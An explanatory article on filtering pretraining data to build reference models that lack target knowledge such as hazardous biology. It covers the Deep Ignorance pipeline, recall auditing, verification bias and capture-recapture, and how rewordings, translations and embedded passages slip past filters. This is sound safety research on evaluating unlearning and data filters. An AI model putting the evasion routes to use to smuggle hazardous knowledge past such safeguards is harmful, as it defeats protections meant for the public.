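# Leakage in Filtered Training Data and the Reliability of Knowledge-Free Reference Models

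## What a knowledge-free reference model is and how filtering produces one

A knowledge-free reference model, or reference model for short, is a large language model that never learned a particular body of facts or skills, called the target knowledge. The text used to train language models usually includes things developers would rather the models did not know, such as private records or laboratory methods that could help someone build a weapon. To produce a reference model, developers delete this material from the training data and train a new model from scratch. They can also try to remove the knowledge after training by altering the finished model, which researchers call machine unlearning. Researchers can then compare the unlearned model with the reference model, which shows how a model behaves when it never learned the target knowledge.

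The name is somewhat optimistic, since a reference model is only as ignorant as the filter behind it was thorough.

### Why a low score needs something to compare it with

If an unlearned model fails a test of the target knowledge, either the knowledge is gone or the model still has it and no longer shows it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which unlearning lowered a model's score nearly to chance on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Further training on only five examples, all from material the model was supposed to keep, brought its score back to within two percentage points of the original.

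Rebounds can be hard to interpret because the model can learn from the test itself. TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, was written after the small model Phi-1.5 was released, so Phi-1.5 could not have known anything about them. Yet when Feng and colleagues trained it on questions about some of these authors, its score rose on questions about the others. Prompts can also contain answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that an optimized prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) holds about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers that such a prompt had drawn out of an unlearned model. So an evaluator who sees a rebound has to know how much a model that never had the knowledge would gain from the same training or prompt.

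In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison under controlled conditions. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same size on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two models' predicted probabilities) was close to zero. The two models' outputs now showed about equally little knowledge of Korean. But when the researchers trained both on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and been trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as fast as the English-only model. The result was the same in arithmetic, where multiplication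 and division were the skills to be removed.

Further training of this kind is a relearning test, and it needs the twin: one learning curve on its own has nothing to be fast or slow against. (Terms vary between papers. Lee and colleagues call the never-trained model the "oracle" and use "reference model" for the original that has the capability. Feng and colleagues say "retain model".)

A reference also guards against treating the lowest score as the best one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that a model that never saw the target documents may still give partly correct answers. A model that refuses every question can score near zero, but it does not behave like a model that merely lacks the knowledge. Of the four benchmarks the paper reviews, TOFU and MUSE come with a retrained reference, but RWKU and WMDP do not. Several later papers use TOFU but omit the reference.

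The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no existing method reliably matches retraining without the unwanted data, and that similar benchmark scores do not imply equal forgetting. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), which examines unlearned models' internal representations, uses a newly trained reference model for each division of the data into what to keep and what to forget. Retraining like this would settle many disputes about forgetting, but few groups can afford it for a large language model. A $476,000 compute contract covered the pretraining runs for the 6.9-billion-parameter models described below.

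### "Never saw these documents" and "does not have this knowledge"

People who say that a model never learned something may mean that it was not trained on certain documents, or that it lacks certain knowledge. The first can easily be true without the second. If a developer deletes one review article on a virus but leaves a hundred others that cover the same material, a model trained on the remaining data will still have nearly all the knowledge in the deleted article.

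Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the distinction a formal shape. Let D be the training data, A the training procedure and S a specified set of documents, so that A(D∖S) is a model trained on everything except S. They call the attempt to match this model "untraining". Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so A(D∖S) is a distribution over possible models, and matching it means matching a distribution. On the usual definition, an altered model U counts as a match if, for every set R of possible parameter values,

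Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models exchanged, where ε and δ are small tolerances. One practical consequence is that any single reference model is one draw from the distribution, and a second run with another random seed would give a slightly different standard.

Let S_full be every example in D that conveys the target. Triantafillou and colleagues use "unlearning" only for attempts to match A(D∖S_full), a model that never trained on any instance of the concept. Untraining is the relevant standard when someone exercises a legal right to have personal data deleted, even if the model can still answer by generalizing from other people's data. That remaining ability matters a great deal when the knowledge is hazardous.

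Even A(D∖S_full) is not guaranteed to lack the target knowledge. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) put the field's phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks because retraining removes only what is directly observable in the data. A model trained without a particular phone number may still generate it, having learned what phone numbers look like. The researchers also doubt that anyone can draw the boundary of S_full without arbitrary choices. For example, a developer who wants an image model to know nothing about Spiderman might delete every copyrighted picture of him but miss pictures of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue would probably work, but it would also delete a lot of data that nobody meant to remove.

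A developer who filters out target knowledge is aiming for the second of these standards, a model without the knowledge, but filtering can't guarantee that either standard is met. The developer can be confident that the model wasn't trained on the documents the filter removed. It may still have been trained on other copies or retellings that the filter missed. Even if it wasn't, it could have inferred the knowledge from documents that no sensible filter would flag.

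Filtering does not make sense for some targets. Triantafillou and colleagues cite edge detection, which a model may learn from so many different examples that there is no natural S_full to delete. Factual knowledge is a better candidate because it tends to come from a small, identifiable part of the data.

### Counting a filter's errors

In a hypothetical example, a developer filters a corpus of one million documents, 1,000 of which contain target knowledge.

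| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents | 4,100 | 994,900 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all target material that the filter removes, here 900 out of 1,000 documents, or 90%. Precision is the share of removed documents that are target material, here 900 out of 5,000, or 18%. The 100 target documents in the "keeps" column are false negatives, which stay in the training data as leaked material. The 4,100 harmless documents that the filter removes are false positives. Removing them is over-filtering, which leaves the reference model without knowledge it should have kept.

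Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure, because this filter sorts 99.58% of documents correctly and a filter that removed nothing would sort 99.9% correctly. Recall matters most for a reference model, but it is also the hardest to measure. It depends on the "keeps" column, and nobody has read the 995,000 documents there to find the 100 the filter missed.

Many filters give each document a score, for instance an estimated probability that it contains target material, and remove every document that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more documents, so recall rises or stays the same, but precision usually falls.

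Chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. It is a reference point for the finished model's score, not a measure of the filter. A model that lacks the filtered knowledge should score near chance but may score above it, since general knowledge can be enough to rule out one or two wrong options.

### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public family of filtered models, which will serve as the running example. The team came from EleutherAI (a research group that releases open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They mainly wanted to know whether filtering makes openly released models harder to tamper with, but they also offer the models as a test bed for unlearning.

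The filter's description of the target comes from the WMDP-Bio test, whose makers collected 24,453 papers containing the target knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. The target papers include those used to write the test's questions. This ties the filter closely to the test, which is convenient for an experiment but is a reason to be careful when generalizing from the results.

The first stage of the pipeline is a blocklist, a list of terms that mark a document for removal or closer review. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 of the target papers and extract scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text. (That figure comes from the appendix, which describes the procedure. The paper's main text says the terms came from all 24,453 target papers.) They then asked the same model to confirm that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk.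 Finally, they kept only terms for which target papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences in the labeled collection, which left 6,178. A published sample of 100 includes "filoviruses" and "subgenus sarbecovirus", but also terms so broad that they will flag a good deal of ordinary biology, such as "bioinformatics" and "taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme in everyday laboratory use.

The filter flags a document only if it contains two or more blocklist terms, and about nine in ten documents pass without further review.

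In the full pipeline, flagged documents go on to a classifier filter, a trained model that scores each one for target content. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, a text classifier small enough to run over millions of documents, and trained it on 198,184 labeled examples, about a third of them target material. The expert-labeled papers were all scientific articles, and the researchers worried that the same facts might appear on the web in a lecture or an exam. So they added web documents labeled by Llama 3.3 70B and had a smaller Llama model rewrite every target paper three times, each time as a lecture transcript, an exam or an article. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

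The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two stages with three sentences, relaxing the two-term rule for simplicity. A sentence about Albert Camus contains no blocked terms, so it passes. Advice to cover your cough contains the blocked term "pathogens", so it goes to the classifier, which clears it. A sentence that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen also goes to the classifier, which removes it.

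The researchers applied these filters to two datasets. Pretraining used DCLM, an English-language web corpus of about 410 million documents, or 500 billion tokens. A shorter phase called annealing then used 50 billion tokens, half from further web pages and the rest from sources such as academic papers, Wikipedia and instruction-following examples. They made the annealing data rich in science because the filters would have had little to prevent if the unfiltered model hadn't learned the target knowledge well.

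Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so the filtered models trained on a small part of their data more than once to reach that total. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post stresses that parameter counts and training settings were the same for all models, which lets the group attribute differences between them to the data.

| Model | Pretraining data | Annealing data |
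|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | No filter | No filter |
| Strong filter | Blocklist alone (8.42% of documents removed) | Blocklist alone (9.36%) |
| Weak filter | Blocklist alone (8.42%) | Blocklist, then classifier (4.96%) |
| End-to-end weak filter | Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist, then classifier |
| Extra-weak filter | Blocklist, then classifier with a higher threshold (0.94%) | The same (2.02%) |

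In the pretraining corpus, 8.42% is roughly 34.5 million documents. The paper's "weak filter" label can mislead, because that model's pretraining data was filtered as strictly as the strong-filter model's, and the two differ only in the annealing phase. In that phase, the researchers also replaced removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science about constant. A filter's strength depends heavily on the score above which its classifier removes documents, which is 0.5 for the extra-weak filter and 0.0105 for the ordinary weak filter.

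The strong filter has fewer stages because adding a classifier can only reduce the number of documents removed. The classifier reviews only the documents that the blocklist has flagged, so it can put documents back but can't catch any that the blocklist missed. Each document it puts back is either harmless or a target document that leaks into the training data. In the invented corpus above, if a classifier reviews the 5,000 flagged documents, confirms 95% of the 900 target ones and clears 80% of the 4,100 harmless ones, precision rises from 18% to 51% and recall falls from 90% to 85.5%. No setting of the classifier could raise recall above 90%.

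O'Brien and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which fewer false positives mean more false negatives, and say they preferred to over-filter. Filtering added only 0.83% to the computation of a training run even with both stages applied to all the data, so saving compute was not the reason. Over-filtering is easy to defend for a reference model, because leaked material undermines the model's purpose. However, the strong filter also removed harmless biology text that used two of the 6,178 terms, so a model trained on the remaining data may differ from the unfiltered one in more than the target knowledge.

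## How to measure what a filter missed

Evaluators can easily get a high recall figure without searching the documents a filter kept, as the published numbers for the Deep Ignorance blocklist show.

### The blocklist's 98% recall

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of labeled documents. The first contained scientific papers that had not supplied any of the blocklist's terms, along with rewrites of papers as lectures, exams and articles. The second added 7,664 web documents that Llama 3.3 70B had labeled.

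| Test set | Target documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewrites | 9,782 | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| Papers, rewrites and web documents | 10,809 | 98.21% | 44.02% |

The researchers call this recall near-perfect and think the results suggest that the filter probably removes the vast majority of target documents.

The web documents do not support that conclusion. The researchers had Llama label only web documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so none of the 1,027 target documents among them could count as missed. All 1,027 were automatic successes, and the higher recall figure follows from the lower one by arithmetic:

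(9,782 × 0.9802 + 1,027) ÷ 10,809 = 98.21%

The fall in precision has the same cause. The blocklist also flagged the other 6,637 web documents, which were harmless, so they count as false positives. Adding them lowers precision from 58.28% to 44.02%. Neither figure depends on how many target documents the blocklist missed on the web.

The 98.02% figure is good evidence about scientific papers and close derivatives of them, but not about the rest of the web. The test papers come from the same expert-labeled collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms. The rewrites differ a little more from those papers, but a lecture based on a paper about filoviruses will probably still contain the word "filoviruses".

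The web labels are useful for estimating how much target material the blocklist caught. Llama labeled about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged web documents as target material. If these documents are a fair sample of the 34.5 million that the blocklist flagged in the pretraining corpus, it caught about 3.9 million target documents there. Labels on flagged documents, however many there are, can't be used to estimate how many target documents the blocklist missed.

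### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this fault verification bias. It arises when they give the definitive test for a disease mainly to people who screened positive. They then find few of the cases that the screening test missed, which makes that test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) look too high. The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists several other names, including referral bias and work-up bias.

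Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 cancers out of 55, a sensitivity of 91%. But finding 5 cancers in 40 biopsies suggests there are about 50 among all 400 people with normal scans. The same scaling gives about 67 among the 100 people with abnormal scans. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

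This correction is possible only because some people with normal scans had biopsies. It can't be made with the Deep Ignorance web labels, which are like a study in which no one with a normal scan had a biopsy.

Even with some biopsies, the corrected sensitivity can depend heavily on one or two cases. It would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. A published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

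The mistake is common even among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of them. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that analyzing only the flagged documents cannot give a useful upper limit on how many target documents a filter missed. Suppose an evaluator has correctly labeled every flagged document and knows which documents passed the filter. The evaluator would have the same data whether none of the passed documents contained target material or all of them did. Any upper limit that holds in both cases must therefore be at least the total number of passed documents. To get a tighter limit, the evaluator must either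 read some passed documents or assume something about them.

A recall figure can also be too high because the developers tuned the filter on the test documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a blocklist to remove writing about misaligned AI. The blocklist was designed to catch all 230 target documents in a hand-labeled set of 529 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The labeled documents came mainly from web pages containing science-fiction terms and from collections of writing on AI safety. Because perfect recall on the 230 documents was a design goal, it is not evidence of recall on other documents. If the 230 had been a fresh random sample of target documents, catching them all would have shown, with 95% confidence, that recall was above 98.7%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees require developers to finalize the filter before anyone looks at the test labels.

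### Anthropic's filtering experiment

If nobody has labeled any target documents, developers can generate some. A team at Anthropic tried this, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they tried six ways of detecting it:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labeled harmful and harmless text
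- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written description of the prohibited content
- a second version of that prompt, which concentrated on a different aspect of the content
- "holdout loss", which flags a document if a model specialized in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does
- FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of words
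- a search for names on a list of sensitive items, scored by how densely they occur

The harmful test documents were answers to WMDP questions, written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. The harmless ones were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The researchers scored every method except the name search by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The prompted Claude classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Since precision cannot exceed 1, an F1 of 0.94 implies recall of at least about 89% on these documents.

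Running Claude over the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model instead. They also tried two extensions of it. One flagged additional documents using the list of names. The other was a two-step filter that added the prompted Claude classifier, which had the best score.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data with the same number of documents, and tested both on the WMDP questions. Adding the list of names did not consistently help. The two-step filter failed, as models trained on its output did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

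The classifiers' ranking on synthetic documents was a poor predictor of which filter would work. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harmfulness may be too subtle to specify in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. The synthetic test may also have favored the prompted classifier because the same family of model wrote and judged the documents.

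The team chose the small model alone. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). The margin above chance (25%) fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless abilities.

A filter with at least 89% recall on synthetic documents therefore left two thirds of the above-chance score in place. Inference and general knowledge can also keep a score above chance, so this does not mean that two thirds of the target material leaked. The researchers read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched the intended content, which suggests good precision but does not measure recall on real documents.

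### Auditing the documents that passed

The most direct way to measure recall is to label a random sample of the documents that passed and scale the count up to the whole pile. If a sample of *n* documents contains no target material, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the share of target documents in the pile is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This bound is roughly 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A clean sample of 299 documents shows, at the same confidence, that the share is below 1%.

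In a large corpus, even a 1% share of target documents among those that pass the filter is a large number. The Deep Ignorance blocklist passed 91.58% of the pretraining documents, or about 375.4 million. One percent of that is nearly 3.8 million, about as many target documents as the blocklist seems to have caught.

The following calculation is illustrative, because nobody knows the real number of target documents. At a classifier threshold of 0.5, the Deep Ignorance pipeline removed 0.94% of the pretraining corpus, or 3.85 million documents. Suppose that every removed document was a target, and that any targets the pipeline missed are among the 375.4 million documents that the blocklist passed. An evaluator then reads a random sample of 10,000 of the passed documents.

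| True recall | Target documents missed | Expected number in a sample of 10,000 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 79,000 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 95% | 203,000 | 5.4 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 428,000 | 11.4 | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 960,000 | 25.6 | under 0.01% |

An audit of this size would easily expose a filter with 80% recall, but confirming 98% recall is harder. Even if the evaluator finds no target documents, the rule of three only limits the number of missed documents to about 113,000, which corresponds to recall of at least 97%. A filter with 98% recall will usually do worse, because the evaluator should expect to find about two target documents. Finding two raises the limit to about 236,000 missed documents and reduces the lower bound on recall to 94%.

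A more sophisticated audit would still require most of this labeling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out *m* or more missed documents in a pile of *N* takes on the order of *N*/*m* labels, even if nothing is missing and the evaluator chooses each document in light of the earlier labels. In this example, ruling out 79,000 missed documents with simple random sampling would take about 14,000 labels, and none of the labeled documents could be target material.

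Still, labeling 14,000 documents costs little compared with training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. An evaluator would probably use a language model to do most of the labeling, and its errors matter because target documents are so rare. If it wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand, it will produce about ten false finds in a sample that should contain two real ones. An expert can quickly remove these by reading everything the model flags. Target documents that the model fails to flag are a bigger problem. If it flags only 90% of them, finding none in the sample puts the upper limit on the number the filter missed at about 125,000 instead of 113,000.

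The illustration also treats every removed document as target material, but every real filter removes some other material too. To estimate recall, the evaluator therefore has to sample the removed documents as well. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a case in which a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. The evaluator labels 300 unflagged sentences and finds no target material, which gives an upper limit of 853 missed target sentences. The evaluator then labels 500 flagged sentences and finds that 100 are target material, which gives a lower limit of 4,983 caught. Combining the two limits gives recall of at least 85%, with 95% confidence. Finding one target sentence among the 300 would have lowered this to 79%, and finding two would have lowered it to 75%.

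Lawyers have a lot of experience with this problem because they often have to find nearly all the relevant documents in collections of millions during litigation. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that a small sample may contain no missed documents and wrongly suggest perfect recall, which gives people who evaluate their own search methods a reason to keep their samples small. In one of Webber's examples, the true recall is 25%, but samples of 100 documents from each pile give an average estimate of 31%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for exaggerating how precisely sampling can measure recall. A sample of 385 documents, or even 2,400, may reveal a major failure, but it can't guarantee that the search succeeded.

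Before labeling anything, the evaluator must also decide how much target material a document needs to contain to count as a target document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an experiment in removing medical knowledge, where the researchers' document classifier identified 18% of documents as medical. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens according to their token-level classifier, so most of the documents that passed the document classifier contained at least a few. Whether these are misses depends on the definition. A filter could have high recall measured in documents but much lower recall measured in tokens, so it is best to report both.

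### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

A simple random sample of passed documents consists mostly of pages on topics such as football and cooking. Stratified sampling uses the labels more efficiently. The evaluator divides the passed documents into groups, or strata, and samples some of them more heavily than others. The estimated number of missed documents is then

Σ *N*ₛ × *r*ₛ/*n*ₛ,

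where *N*ₛ is the number of documents in stratum *s*, *n*ₛ is the number sampled from it, and *r*ₛ is the number of target documents in the sample. Webber notes that this improves accuracy if the strata differ in how much relevant material they contain.

With a classifier filter, one obvious stratum is the documents that scored just below the threshold. With a blocklist that requires two terms, it is the documents containing exactly one. Another natural stratum in the Deep Ignorance pipeline is the documents that the blocklist flagged but the classifier cleared. The calculation above left out these documents, which number about 30.7 million at a threshold of 0.5.

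Suppose the evaluator reads 2,000 of the cleared documents and finds 10 with target material, then reads 8,000 of the documents that the blocklist passed and finds one. Each find in the cleared stratum represents about 15,300 documents, so the ten suggest about 153,000 misses. The single find in the larger stratum represents about 47,000. The estimated total is about 200,000, and almost a quarter of it comes from one document.

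Sampling only near the threshold would be a mistake. A low score means that the classifier found little resemblance to the target documents in its training data, which could easily be true of a translation or a plain-language explanation. If the classifier fails to recognize some kind of target document, documents of that kind may have some of the lowest scores. The evaluator can sample a smaller fraction of the low-scoring documents, but must read enough of them to put a useful upper limit on how many target documents they include.

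### Adding a second filter

A second filter can find documents that the first one missed, and the overlap between their results can show roughly how many both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch probably contained about half the population.

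If one filter catches *n*₁ target documents, another catches *n*₂, and *m* documents are in both sets, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. For small samples, the Chapman version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, is less biased. The estimated recall of the first filter is *m*/*n*₂, the share of the second filter's catches that the first one also caught.

In the hypothetical corpus with 1,000 target documents, the first filter caught 900. Suppose a second filter catches 600. If the two filters work independently, both will catch about 540 of the same documents, and the estimated total is 900 × 600/540 = 1,000, which is correct. But two filters that look for similar vocabulary will tend to miss the same rewordings. If the overlap is 590, the estimated total is only 915, and the first filter's recall appears to be 98% when it is 90%.

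The filters must therefore be independent, which is hard to achieve. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that capture-recapture underestimates the total when a case in one source is more likely to be in the other as well. The review recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can assess the dependence between them, but only one of the studies it covers did so.

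Choosing a very different second filter can cause the opposite error. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of filters for harmful text, a quality classifier removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters flagged as harmful. Deleting 45% of sentences at random would have kept only 55% of them. Two filters that overlap this little would make capture-recapture overestimate the total. Because the quality classifier was not designed to detect harm, its disagreement with the other filters is weak evidence of what they missed.

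Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, describe a better design. They replace the second source with a simple random sample, which is independent of the first source by construction. The first source can then be as unrepresentative as it likes. They applied this to breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta, using reports from hospitals as the first source and the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients as the second. In the simplest version of the method, the estimated total is

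cases in the first source + (cases found only in the random sample ÷ sampling rate).

For a filter, the first term is the number of target documents it caught. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) shows how to correct that term when the first source contains false positives, which here means multiplying the number of removed documents by the filter's precision. The second term is the number of misses estimated from the random audit. If an evaluator reads 10,000 of 375.4 million passed documents and finds two misses, dividing by the sampling rate gives about 75,000 misses in total. So the sound version of capture-recapture needs the same random sample of passed documents, and a second filter can't replace that sample.

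A second filter is more useful for choosing which documents to read. The documents that it flags but the first filter passed are a good stratum to sample heavily. The number of misses an expert confirms there is a lower bound on the total number missed, whether or not the two filters are independent.

Lawyers have tried a similar approach to decide when to stop searching. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a capture-recapture formula to estimate how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find. The standard review procedure did not suit the formula, so the researchers had to design a new way to sample documents. In simulations, a cautious version based on the 95% confidence interval required less reading than earlier methods to reach similar recall. These results are encouraging, but filter developers would have to make similar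 changes to their own procedures.

### Planting test documents

A random audit will contain few examples of any particular kind of miss. To find out whether a filter catches, say, Spanish translations of virology papers, it is easier to make some and run the filter on them. The evaluator starts with target documents that the developers did not use to build the filter and makes several variants of each, such as a rewording that avoids technical terms, a translation, a summary, and a harmless article with one target passage inserted. The evaluator then runs the filter on the variants and calculates recall separately for each type.

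Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define two overall measures for such a test: the probability that at least one variant of a document gets past the filter, and the average share of variants that do. The two can differ widely. If every document has ten variants and the filter always misses the Spanish one but catches the rest, the first measure is 100% and the second is 10%. The first matters more if the model can learn something from a single surviving copy, and the second matters more if it needs many copies.

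An evaluator can estimate the average share of a document's variants that escape the filter by testing one randomly chosen variant of each document, which keeps the statistics exact. If the filter catches all 300 variants, one from each of 300 documents, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the average share escaping is below 1.3%. This bound applies only to variants produced by the same method, so a filter that catches every paraphrase by one language model may still miss paraphrases by people.

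O'Brien and colleagues' rewrites were a mild test of this kind, and the blocklist caught nearly all of the papers and rewrites combined. Researchers could make the test harder by telling the rewriting model to avoid every term on the blocklist, or to write for a reader with no scientific training.

Chen and colleagues saw a classifier do very well on synthetic text but fail on real text, which is a reason not to rely on planted documents alone. Planted documents also can't show how common each type of miss is. A filter that misses 40% of translations may leak very little if the corpus is almost entirely English, as the Deep Ignorance pretraining data is. The evaluator still needs a random audit to estimate total leakage, and should use any misses it finds as models for the next round of planted documents. If the developers then use those misses to improve the filter, they need a fresh random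 sample to measure the new recall.

Documents planted to test the filter can also contaminate the training data. They contain target knowledge, and any that pass the filter will end up in the training data unless someone removes them. The safest approach is to run the filter on them separately and never add them to the corpus.

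## What gets through: rewordings, other languages and passages inside harmless documents

Planted documents help only if they resemble the material that gets past filters. Much of the evidence about what gets past comes from researchers with other aims, such as keeping test questions out of training data or building models that know nothing about events after a certain year. The content they filter out is harmless and easy to recognize, so leaks are easier to trace than leaks of hazardous biology would be. In all these cases a filter missed content that someone had written down, which is a separate problem from a model inferring facts.

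### Rewordings

The simplest filters look for matching strings. GPT-3's developers searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both a training document and a test question, and GPT-4's developers searched for shared 50-character sequences. Replacing every thirteenth word would defeat the first check, and an ordinary paraphrase changes far more than that. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that reworded test questions could get past standard checks, and that training on them raised a model's score on the originals.

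In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for "semantic duplicates" of test problems that were already there. A training example is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, however different the wording. For instance, one test problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data included a function that does this by a different method and with different variable names.

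The search covered about 260 GB of text: 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages. The researchers used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each test problem, they took the closest 0.1% of training examples in each of five datasets and had a Gemini model judge whether up to 100 of them were duplicates. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 75.9% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The true CodeForces figure is probably higher, because the judge missed 30% of one type of duplicate in a hand-labeled sample.

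Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several published string-matching methods on the duplicates. GPT-4's method removed the most, but only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures may slightly understate how well string matching works, because Olmo's developers had already cleaned their data and may have removed some of the easiest duplicates to catch before the search began.

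Many of the duplicates were probably written independently. Flattening a list is a standard exercise that plenty of programmers have solved without seeing the test. Target knowledge is often duplicated in the same way, since many people explain the same laboratory method independently. A filter that removes every copy of a known set of documents can therefore leave most of their content in the corpus.

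A blocklist handles rewording better than string matching does because the terms can appear in any order, but it still depends on authors using those terms. The Deep Ignorance blocklist includes "taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories use to copy DNA. A school worksheet might explain how to copy DNA without naming the enzyme, by telling students to heat the sample until the two strands separate, cool it so that short starter pieces attach, and let a heat-resistant enzyme copy each strand. If the worksheet contains fewer than two blocklist terms, it enters the training data without being checked by the classifier, even if the classifier would have recognized the content.

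Searching by meaning would catch more of these, and the computing time is not prohibitive. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded their 260 GB in about two days on eight H100 processors. At that rate, and at roughly four bytes per token, embedding the 500 billion tokens of Deep Ignorance pretraining data would take about 120 processor-days. O'Brien and colleagues used about the same amount for their whole filtering run, which took a day and a half on 80 H100s.

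The harder part is deciding which similar documents are target material. In the Olmo data, 60–85% of the pairs with a similarity score above 0.8 were duplicates, and almost none of the low-scoring pairs were. But the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, so the results of an embedding search need a second, more careful check.

### Other languages

Translation changes nearly every word. An English blocklist may still catch part of the technical literature in French or Spanish, where some scientific names and gene symbols stay the same, but it will catch much less in Russian or Chinese. Developers of English-language models usually rely on an earlier filter to remove foreign-language text from the corpus, and that filter also lets some of it through.

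The best-known case is GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on 40 GB of text from about 8 million web pages, after removing pages that were not in English. To test whether it could translate, they gave it a few pairs of English and French sentences followed by a new sentence. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a person, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. It scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary.

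Even so, the researchers had not expected the model to translate at all. They ran a language detector over the training data and found about 10 MB of French, or 0.025% of the text. Their examples are mostly English pages that quote some French and explain it. In one, a man who hates the word "perfume" says it is somewhat better in French, "parfum". A filter that judges whole pages will correctly label this page as English and keep it.

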